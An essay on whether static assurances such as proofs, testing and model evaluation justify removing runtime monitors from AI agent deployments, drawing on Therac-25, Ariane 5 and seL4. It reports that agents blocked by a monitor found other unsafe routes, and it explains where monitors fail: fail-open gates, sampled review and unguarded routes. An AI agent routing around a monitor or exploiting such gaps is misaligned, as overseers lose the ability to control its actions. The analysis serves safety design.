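# When Static Assurances Justify Removing Runtime Monitors from AI Deployments

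## What static assurance and runtime monitoring each establish

A static assurance is evidence, gathered before deployment, about how a system will behave. It may be a mathematical proof, an automatic analysis of the program text, a test campaign or an evaluation of a trained AI model. A runtime monitor is a program, device or person that watches the system in operation and can record, warn, block or hand over control. Many systems that could do serious harm have some of each. Monitors cost money, slow things down and sometimes stop harmless work, so a developer with strong static assurances has a reason to remove them. The question of whether to do so is decades older than modern AI, but it has become pressing now that companies let language models send email, move money and change software.

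### Assumptions and specification

Every static result is a conditional claim that the system meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. The specification defines what the system must or must not do. The assumptions are conditions that the proof or analysis takes as given, such as working hardware or an input below a certain size.

Suppose a manufacturer proves that an infusion pump's software never gives a patient more than 10 mg of morphine in any clock hour. The software controls volume but cannot measure morphine, and the dose is the volume multiplied by the drug's concentration in the bag. So the manufacturer derives the dose limit from a proof that the pump never releases more than 10 mL in a clock hour and an assumption that the bag holds the concentration on its label, 1 mg/mL.

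Real theorems look much the same. AI agents recently rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof). According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the main theorem is that compressing any input smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. The size limit is a written assumption, but the proof also relies on unwritten ones. Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) includes the specification, verifier, compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware in this base.

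A static result can mislead when one of its assumptions is false. If a nurse hangs a bag of 5 mg/mL, the invented pump can deliver 50 mg in an hour even though the proof is still valid. A similar error happened in a Dutch hospital in 2019. *Serious Adverse Events after a Single Shot of Intrathecal Morphine* (Koning, Reussien and colleagues, 2022) describes syringes labelled as containing 50 micrograms of morphine per millilitre that actually contained 1,000. Six patients received twenty times the intended dose. Four had serious adverse events, and all six survived. The pharmacy that filled the syringes had not routinely tested their concentration before release.

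A proof can also mislead because its specification is wrong or incomplete. The pump's limit applies to each clock hour, so the pump may give 10 mg at 1:59 and another 10 mg at 2:01 without breaking any rule that the manufacturer proved. In the Lean version of zlib, nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archive files, and a 156-byte file with a false size in its header crashed it. Language models have so far been poor at writing specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

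Lastly, the proof or the tool that checks it may contain an error. The kernel of a proof assistant is the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs. Lean (2026) announced in a July 2026 release note that it had fixed a kernel bug through which malicious code could get a proof of a falsehood accepted. The practical danger was small, because such code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already bypass the check by cruder means, and the bug did not affect the checking method that Lean recommends for untrusted proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a contradiction that arose even though the kernel was sound. Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string for a slice at an enormous position, while the compiled version returned the whole string. Together, these results implied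 that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. The proof needed an option that lets proofs rely on compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem shows whether the proof used this option.

There is some evidence on which of these causes is most common. Fonseca and colleagues searched three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the proved protocols, although they looked for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the zlib experiment had a similar result. An AI agent ran 105 million tests with inputs generated to break the program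 and found no memory fault in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every Lean program.

### Stronger and weaker static evidence

Machine-checked proof ranks first because it covers every case that the assumptions allow and checking it requires little trust. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists independent versions of its kernel in several programming languages. A sceptic can check the same proof with more than one of them, so a bug in a single kernel need not determine whether the proof is accepted.

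A static analyser is sound if every program it passes is free of a given fault on every possible run. Sound analysers work automatically, but they reject some good programs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of checking that programs eventually stop. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, but an analyser can accept only those that stop within 100 steps, which means rejecting a harmless program that needs 101. Analysers also tend to check for general faults such as stray memory access, and a pump without any such fault can still give too much morphine.

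Statistical testing checks a random sample of cases rather than every case. Testers draw trials from the conditions they expect in use and count failures. If the pump fails in a fraction *p* of treatments, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the pump fails in fewer than about one treatment in a thousand. Supporting a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many failure-free trials, and both limits apply only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled.

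Evaluation of a trained model is the weakest of the four, especially when the model is an agent that chooses its own steps and uses software tools. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026), a review of 262 papers, explains why ordinary testing works poorly for agents. The same starting point can lead to different runs. Failures often arise in the interactions between the planner, memory, tools and users, which tests of single components miss. A goal such as "use tools safely" has no exact specification to test against. The agent's surroundings change, and its behaviour can drift as its memory fills and its developers update it. Only 14 of the 262 papers deal mainly with whether a result stays valid over time.

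This order ranks evidence by how firmly it supports its conclusion. A proof of a trivial property can still be less useful than a rough test of the property that matters.

### What monitors do

The least intrusive monitors only keep a log. Others warn an operator, block an action, ask a person for approval, or switch to a simpler fallback, as in the runtime assurance designs that aircraft engineers use. The most important difference for safety is whether a monitor holds an action until its check finishes, because otherwise it cannot prevent the action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates monitors that only observe an AI agent from those that hold an operation until they reach a verdict. Designers must also choose whether a monitor that crashes or takes too long lets the action through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

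Monitors in AI deployments take a few common forms. Classifiers, often smaller AI models, screen what users send to a model and what it sends back. Gates control an agent's access to its tools. For example, *Agentao*, a framework for running agents, combines permission modes, policy rules and confirmation requests. *Agentao* (2026) states that these controls do not amount to a formal proof of safety, since they depend on correct configuration and on the host system. Human or automated reviewers read logs after the event, while human supervisors watch live and can step in.

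The reliability of a gate depends heavily on the kind of rule it applies. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether total transfers to one recipient have exceeded the daily cap, or whether the user has revoked access. But whether an email contains personal information is a matter of judgement, in practice made by a classifier that misses some violations and blocks some innocent messages. Given the same information, even the best achievable rule can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

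A high block rate may also overstate the benefit of blocking individual actions. Dantas and colleagues cite a single study, limited to customer-service agents, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

A monitor's guarantee is also conditional. Ferrando proves that a gate keeps an agent's completed actions safe if every action with an effect passes through a gate, the gate checks actions one at a time against what has actually happened, it rejects every unsafe action, and a rejection or a failure stops the action. An agent with one unguarded route to the internet violates the first condition.

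### What a monitor cannot enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies guarantees that no monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps of a single execution as they occur and can respond only by halting the program. Because such a monitor has no information about later steps or other possible runs, any policy it enforces must be one that each execution satisfies or violates independently of other executions. Any violation must also occur within a finite number of steps, after which no later step can repair it. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties and summarize them as "nothing bad happens".

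Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program.

The rule that a patient who presses the pump's button eventually receives a dose is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A monitor can never detect a violation of this rule, because the dose may still come however long the patient has waited, and halting the pump would hardly help. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor still cannot enforce a deadline measured in seconds, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. A monitor cannot enforce secrecy either, because whether a program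 leaks a secret depends on what it would have output had the secret been different, and a single run does not contain that information. A proof or analysis can deal with both kinds of rule because it considers all possible executions at once.

The result is often overstated. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors that can hold back actions and insert new ones enforce more than safety properties. Such a monitor could ensure that a confirmation follows every payment by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray proves that the usual gate on an agent's tool calls cannot do this, because it must allow or refuse each payment immediately and payments are final. There are also monitors for secrecy. Those in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compare several runs, and *Efficient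 Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes a technique that runs the program several times at different security levels. Hamlen and colleagues add that a monitor with access to the program text could analyse it statically when the program loads and enforce whatever the analysis can decide. "Only static" therefore applies to monitors that watch one run, do not analyse the program and can only halt it. Many monitors in use are of this kind.

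A proof and a halting monitor can duplicate each other only on safety properties. If a proof guarantees liveness or secrecy, removing a halting monitor does not remove a backup for that guarantee.

### What removal can mean

Switching a monitor off is the clearest case of removal, but developers more often narrow its coverage to fewer users, tools or types of event. This can change the results of the monitor's rules. Ferrando describes a rule that counts an approval as recent if it lies within the last six events. Filtering out routine diagnostic events makes the last six events reach further back in time, so the rule can count an old approval as recent.

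Developers can also have the monitor check only a random sample of actions. A reviewer who reads 1% of an agent's actions, and recognises every harmful one she reads, will miss a single harmful action 99% of the time. If the agent repeats that action 300 times, her chance of catching it at least once is about 95%, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Sampling therefore suits harm that builds up slowly but is close to useless against a single irreversible act.

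A monitor may keep logging after it has lost the power to block. Investigators still have their evidence, and an operator may be able to limit the damage, but the action has already gone through. A gate that fails open leaves the monitor in the same state whenever the monitor is overloaded, even though no one decided to remove its power to block.

### Keep, drop or replace

Those who would keep monitors alongside even a strong proof argue that a proof cannot reveal mistakes in its own assumptions or specification, so something outside it has to catch them. The Dutch hospital discovered its mislabelled syringes because staff noticed four patients with serious side effects in a short time. Mirto and colleagues likewise call for continued oversight of AI agents after deployment. This argument depends on the two layers being independent, and the measurable benefit of the second depends on how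 often both would fail together. A monitor that calculated the pump's dose from the label on the bag would repeat the pump's error, whereas a nurse who checks the patient's breathing would not.

The argument for removing monitors is that a check on a proved property will find no violations. Schneider wrote that a program needs no enforcement at run time if someone can prove that it obeys the policy. He pointed to proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof of its good behaviour and the receiving computer checks the proof before running it. Hamlen and colleagues note that static checks do not slow a program down, while a monitor usually does and may detect a violation only late in a run, when someone has to undo half-finished work. For the pump, a runtime check that the software never requests more than 10 mL in a clock hour duplicates what the theorem already proves. Removing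 it loses only some protection against a faulty compiler or chip. But the theorem assumes that the concentration in the bag is correct, so removing a sensor that measures it would remove a check on that assumption.

A third position would replace general monitors with assumption monitors such as these sensors, which check at run time whether the conditions behind the proof still hold. The hospital's remedy applied the same idea before use, by routinely testing the drug concentration in small batches of syringes. Fonseca and colleagues offer some support from software. Their testing tool ignores the proved code and concentrates on the interfaces between it and everything else. It detects 13 of their 16 bugs, though it does so before deployment. An assumption monitor works only if someone has already written the assumption down and found a way to measure it. A concentration sensor would not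 have detected that the pump's limit resets on the hour. This problem is worse for a trained model, because an evaluation seldom comes with a complete list of the conditions under which its result holds.

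## Protections left out of Therac-25 and Ariane 5

Two well-documented accidents followed decisions to omit protections that engineers had judged unnecessary. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine without many of its predecessor's hardware safeguards. The partners in Europe's Ariane 5 rocket programme left three number conversions unguarded in its navigation software. Neither group had a formal proof that the protections were unnecessary. They relied on weaker evidence from fault analysis, design review and testing done before use.

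### From interlocks to software checks

A medical linear accelerator fires a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration and the electrons treat the tissue directly. For deeper tissue, the machine fires a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that converts it to X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then evens out the X-rays and absorbs much of their energy. In a machine that does both, the main hazard is the strong beam coming on without the target and filter in place. The Therac-25 carried the target, filter and magnets on a rotating turntable. The turntable also had a third position, with a mirror that let staff aim with ordinary light while the beam was off.

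No official body ever investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The earlier Therac-20 was developed from a machine that hospitals had used without any computer, and its own computer only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored how the electron beam was spread, and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically prevent operation in an unsafe state) protected against other hazards. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start, and the same software both moved the turntable and checked its position. The company saw no need to duplicate all the old hardware protections. It sold the machine from late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven.

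In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the faults that could cause it and gives each a probability. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained, so it counted only computer errors caused by faulty components or random disturbances such as alpha particles. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but gave no justification for either number.

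If these figures are chances per treatment, the rule for failure-free trials given earlier requires about 750 million treatments without a failure to support the larger one at 95% confidence, and 300 billion to support the smaller, far more than any testing could provide. Leveson, in *Medical Devices* (1995), notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. Thirty thousand treatments without a failure would support a limit of about one failure in ten thousand. The figures may have been reasonable for random hardware faults, but the analysis did not cover mistakes in the software, which AECL was relying on to replace interlocks.

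### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those who receive it. The table gives the dose estimates that Leveson and Turner collected for the six known accidents, most of which affected a small part of the body.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
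|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Loss of a breast and of the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Death from the overdose after five months |
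| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Death from the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Death in April from related complications |

The causes of the first three accidents remain uncertain. In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and the software looked for changes only at the start of that period. The turntable moved to match the corrected entry, but the beam settings still matched the original one. The software appears not to have checked that the two matched.

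At Yakima in 1987, one of the software checks that replaced an interlock failed. During setup, the program ran a routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes, and the full beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position. A mechanical interlock on the turntable would not have depended on the counter.

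### The same error on the Therac-20

The strongest evidence about the Therac-25's missing interlocks comes from an unplanned comparison with the Therac-20, an older machine whose routines AECL had reused. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that was behind the Tyler deaths. At a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. These faults could occur three times a week and then stop for months. After hearing about Tyler, Borger experimented and found that certain ways of editing a prescription were associated with the blown fuses. Despite the error, the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner conclude that its interlocks had mitigated the error's consequences.

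This comparison is close to a controlled test of the interlocks, but the machines differed in other ways, and it covers only the Tyler error, not the counter at Yakima. Still, the mechanism is clear, because the circuits acted directly on the beam, independently of the software.

The comparison also shows that a monitor can make the component behind it look safer than it is. The fuses had been blowing ever since the Chicago centre acquired its Therac-20, but until the Tyler accidents nobody had connected this with a dangerous error. The machine's injury-free record reflected the software and interlocks together. AECL then reused some of the software without the interlocks, and its quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. Before removing a monitor, a developer therefore needs to know how often it has intervened and why, which an accident-free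 record does not show.

### Independent protections return

AECL had several earlier chances to restore an independent check. After the Hamilton accident it could not reproduce the fault, but suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned that part of the system and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. A consultant to the clinic recommended adding a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for an independent interlock in November 1985, but AECL did not install one at the time. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant.

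The company's assurances also made the people who still monitored the machine less likely to suspect it. The Yakima physicist later wrote that, after the company claimed such an improvement, staff examining the December 1985 burn had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had taught her the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

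After the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. Leveson and Turner quote an internal memo in which an FDA director accepted that AECL's proposed corrections might fix the known errors, but thought there might be others that could cause serious injury. AECL's final plan of July 1987 therefore went beyond software fixes, adding a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, a potentiometer on the turntable, and an interlock to ensure that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. The pulse circuit could stop an overdose whatever software error had caused it. According to an AECL manager, changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima accident, but nobody had yet installed them.

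Static analysis still helped AECL decide where to add interlocks. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes how an outside consultant inspected the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no path by which the code for beam shut-off, symmetry control or dose calibration could perform incorrectly, and AECL added no hardware interlocks for these functions. The inspection found no faulty path in the code for beam scanning or energy selection either, but that code was complex and time was short. The result therefore did not give high confidence, and AECL fitted interlocks that worked without the computer.

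The 1983 analysis did not distinguish between finding no fault and having good reason to believe there is none. According to the sidebar, it was questionable to call any part of such a complicated program straightforward. It was also wrong, according to the sidebar, for AECL to apply the new failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour to every software fault, as if all faults were equally likely.

### Seven conversions on Ariane 5

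AECL's first analysis left out software errors, whereas the Ariane engineers examined their software operation by operation. Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, and their software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

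The project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the computer in each unit, and guarding every operation against errors would have added to the load. Engineers therefore looked for operations that could raise an exception, an error that interrupts a program. They found seven variables that might cause one when the software converted them from floating-point numbers to integers. They protected four but not the other three, reasoning that their values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together.

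One of the three was the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the variable within its limit for as long as the calculation ran. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine started, the software tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The value exceeded that limit, so the conversion raised an exception.

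A comparison with Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have revealed the problem, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The source code contained no reason for leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of other documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this.

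Testing did not reveal the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for vibration and other environmental factors, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, software models replaced the real units. The project had made this choice in 1992, partly because it regarded the units as already fully qualified. Lions accepts the technical arguments for the choice, but adds that including the real system could have exposed the failure. The system tests therefore relied on unit tests based on a specification that omitted the new trajectory.

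The second unit gave no protection because it ran the same software on identical hardware and measured the same movements. Duplication works well against a component wearing out but offers little protection against a design error that both copies share. The standby unit failed first, and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

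Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), based partly on an interview with Board member Colin O'Halloran, describes a guard that programmers wrote and then removed to save processing time. The Board's report instead describes an analysis that led engineers to protect four variables and leave three unprotected. The report is the better authority because it appeared within weeks of the accident, after the Board had examined the code. In both accounts, the engineers judged the protection unnecessary.

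### Reused software in a new environment

The calculation that failed was part of a function that aligns the navigation unit before lift-off, and it had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart without a new alignment, which would take 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept it for commonality, and the Board presumed this was because it seemed unwise to change software that had worked well.

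That caution has some merit, since every rewrite can introduce new errors. But the project kept the code the same while changing the conditions that made it safe. The Therac-25 went wrong in a similar way. Protective circuits made an editing error in the Therac-20's software harmless, and Ariane 4's trajectory did the same for an unprotected conversion. These conditions were not part of the code and did not carry over to the new systems. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes more generally that nobody can judge whether software is safe by looking at the software alone.

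Leveson argues that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, so checking a program against its requirements misses most of the danger. The Ariane 5 failure supports her view, because the supplier of the navigation unit had followed its specification. A proof about the reused code could still have helped. To prove that the conversion could never overflow, an engineer would have had to state an upper limit on the horizontal bias. Reviewers could then have compared this limit with Ariane 5's trajectory, although the proof would not have forced them to.

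Several of the Board's fourteen recommendations would make such comparisons routine. It asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values equipment would supply, and to check each against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also asked for specifications and tests to include trajectory data, and for the documents that justify decisions to get as much attention as the code. Leveson and Turner go further and suggest that completely rewriting software with a simple design may sometimes be safer than reusing it.

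### How the systems responded to errors

Ariane 5's navigation computer detected the overflow, although the accident is often described as the result of a missing check. The specification required the computer to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. According to the Lions report, the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". A restart was not feasible because a computer that has shut down in flight cannot easily recalculate the rocket's orientation.

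Shutting down a unit made sense for random hardware failures, the faults the Ariane programme had concentrated on, because a healthy unit could take over. Here both units were healthy, and both were shut down. In the Board's view, they could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle that the overflow did not itself cause the failure. The damage began when the detection logic treated the overflow as a sign of broken hardware.

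The accident is therefore weaker evidence against leaving out a check than it first appears. A guard on the horizontal bias would probably have saved the rocket, but ignoring the overflow would probably have saved it too, because nothing in flight needed the result of the alignment. The unprotected conversion was dangerous because any exception shut the computer down. When the engineers decided which variables to protect, they considered how likely an overflow was, but they seem to have thought much less about what the computer would do if one occurred.

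The Therac-25 had nearly the opposite fault. At Tyler, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", but the software classified the fault as a minor pause, so the operator could continue by pressing one key. The manual did not explain the code. The strong beam had also overwhelmed the radiation detectors, so the display wrongly showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. Pauses were common, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In the March accident, the operator pressed the key, and the patient felt a second shock as he was getting up to find help. At Hamilton, the operator had resumed treatment four times.

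The automatic cut-off was also slow because it required three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. In the accidents at Tyler, the machine delivered the doses in less than a second. In November 1985 the Canadian regulator had asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. Under the final plan, any interruption from the dose-measuring system suspended treatment, and the operator had to re-enter all the settings.

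These cases call for different responses because a radiotherapy machine has a safe state and a rocket in flight does not. A monitor can stop radiotherapy on weak evidence because switching off the beam delays the patient's treatment. A rocket is destroyed if its navigation is switched off, so its monitor needs a way to isolate an error and carry on. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted this approach for later flights. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that engineers would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, simulate real trajectories on the navigation unit's electronics, and stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault.

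## Where defects appeared in verified kernels, compilers and servers

Unlike the software of the Therac-25 and Ariane 5, some programs have machine-checked proofs, and several are now old enough to have a record of defects. The best documented are seL4, the core of an operating system; CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language; and three research servers, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. People have searched all of them hard for errors and found almost none in the code that the proofs cover, but they have regularly found errors in the code, hardware and tools around it.

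### seL4's chain of proofs

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the few functions that need full control of the machine. Its developers completed the first proof of its code on 29 July 2009. seL4 is mainly used to isolate programs from each other. For example, a car's brake software could share a computer with an unverified entertainment system, and a fault in the entertainment system should not affect the brakes.

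The proofs connect four levels: security properties, a specification, the C source code and the binary (the machine instructions that run). According to the seL4 project, the specification defines exactly how the kernel behaves. A proof of functional correctness shows that the C code behaves only as the specification describes, which rules out whole classes of programming error, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Another proof shows that the specified behaviour prevents a program from changing data without permission (integrity), interfering with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learning their information without permission (confidentiality). Because the C code behaves only as specified, it has these properties too.

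The remaining step is the translation from C code to binary. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. An automatic tool now proves that the compiled program behaves the same way as the C code. On processors the tool supports, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

The security theorems also depend on how a developer sets up the system. Two components are not isolated if the developer gives them write access to each other. For some configurations, the kernel comes with a verified program that sets up the components at start-up from a description of what each one may access.

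Each seL4 theorem applies only to listed configurations, which specify a processor type and a set of build options. *The seL4 verification project*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, lists the binary proof for two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, proved functional correctness on RISC-V for a configuration in which critical and less critical tasks share a processor. It finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in August 2026. The proof for a kernel running on several processor cores is still in progress, so the existing theorems don't cover seL4 with multicore support switched on.

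### The conditions behind the theorems

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that must hold in practice. Some concern the kernel's own code. On Arm processors, about 340 lines of assembly language handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware, and the proof takes these lines as correct. The proof also starts from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. The developers have reviewed both parts by hand.

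The processor must work as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering. It keeps copies of recently used data in a cache and of recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer. The kernel has to clear or update these copies at the right moments, because otherwise a program could read stale data or reach memory it no longer owns. The proof doesn't cover this work, and assumes that the assembly code does it correctly and without affecting how the kernel behaves.

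Address translation can also change how the kernel accesses its own memory. The developers proved conditions that should keep this memory behaving normally, but they chose those conditions themselves, and the proof checker cannot detect a missing one.

Devices such as network cards often use direct memory access, which means they write to memory without going through the processor. The kernel's proof has to assume that such devices are absent or well behaved, so someone must verify their drivers separately. On some machines, a driver can halt the system by writing to a read-only device register. The project's remedy is to verify that driver too, or to wrap it in a verified component that checks each access. This wrapper is a runtime monitor that the kernel's proof depends on.

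The confidentiality theorem covers only information that passes through storage inside the kernel, so it does not rule out timing channels, through which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers acknowledge that real hardware has channels missing from their model, and Trustworthy Systems lists a proof about timing as work in progress.

The project considers the list a strength because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is fair for the boot code, which someone can read in a day or two. It is less convincing for the assumption that the hardware matches its model, because this one item covers every way a real chip might differ.

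### Why Spectre lies outside the proof

The Spectre attack, which became public in January 2018, exploited such a difference. Modern processors save time by guessing which way a program will branch and running ahead on that guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay in the cache. An attacker can then measure which data loads quickly and work out what the processor read.

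Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, illustrate the problem with two lines of C that read element *i* of an array only if *i* is smaller than the array's length. In a model without guessing, one could prove that this code changes only the parts of the cache that belong to the array and the two other variables. On many real processors, an index beyond the end of the array can still cause a read during the guess, which changes other parts of the cache. The theorem therefore holds for the model but not for those processors.

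The usual formal model also assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but row-hammer attacks change bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A proof of the kernel's code gave no protection against either kind of attack. In April 2018, seL4 (2018) added defences on x86 processors against Spectre and the related Meltdown attack.

Spectre also shows that runtime monitors can be bypassed. The comparison of *i* with the array's length is a runtime check, but the processor executed the code after it speculatively, before the comparison had finished. A second check of the same kind would not have helped, because the leak occurred below the level at which the program's instructions take effect.

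Murray and van Oorschot cite an earlier remark that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions, and they show how hard those assumptions can be to find. Researchers had proved isolation properties for a formal model, about 7,000 lines long, of an Arm processor. The model almost certainly matches no real chip in cases where the processor's manual does not specify an instruction's result. Murray and van Oorschot judge this harmless for the isolation proofs, but noticing it required reading the model carefully. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it.

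### seL4's defects since 2009

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since it finished the integrity proofs. This record covers about 10,000 lines of code and more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including boot code and code that relied on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler. They have also found defects in mature unverified configurations. The table lists security problems the project fixed in three recent releases.

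| Release | Defect | Verified configurations affected? |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Kernel crash on multicore Arm with virtual machines | No |
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Kernel crash from faulty record-keeping for virtual processors on x86 | No |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Kernel crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm | Yes |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Attacker's code could run inside the kernel on x86 with virtual machines | No |
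| 16.0.0, July 2026 | One register not kept separate between threads on Arm with virtual machines | Yes |

The crash in seL4 (2024) occurred only with a combination of options that the project had neither verified nor thoroughly tested. The crash in seL4's notes for version 14.0.0 had been possible since version 4.0.0. An engineer at Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on the kernel, reported it.

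The proof did not expose the two defects that reached verified configurations because both involved operations it assumes are correct. One is cache maintenance, and the other is saving and restoring registers when the processor switches between threads. seL4 (2026) rates the cache defect as critical. A program with enough authority could map and unmap memory in a certain order and keep a permission for a block that was no longer mapped. If it then asked the kernel to do cache maintenance on that block, the kernel accessed an invalid address and crashed the whole system, because it never checked whether the block was still mapped. Every earlier version had this fault.

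The seL4 project counts neither of these as a defect in verified code, so its record remains perfect. That is a reasonable way to judge the proof, but it is less reassuring to someone who chose a verified configuration and saw it crash. The record supports trusting the C code to follow its specification, but not assuming that a machine running seL4 won't crash.

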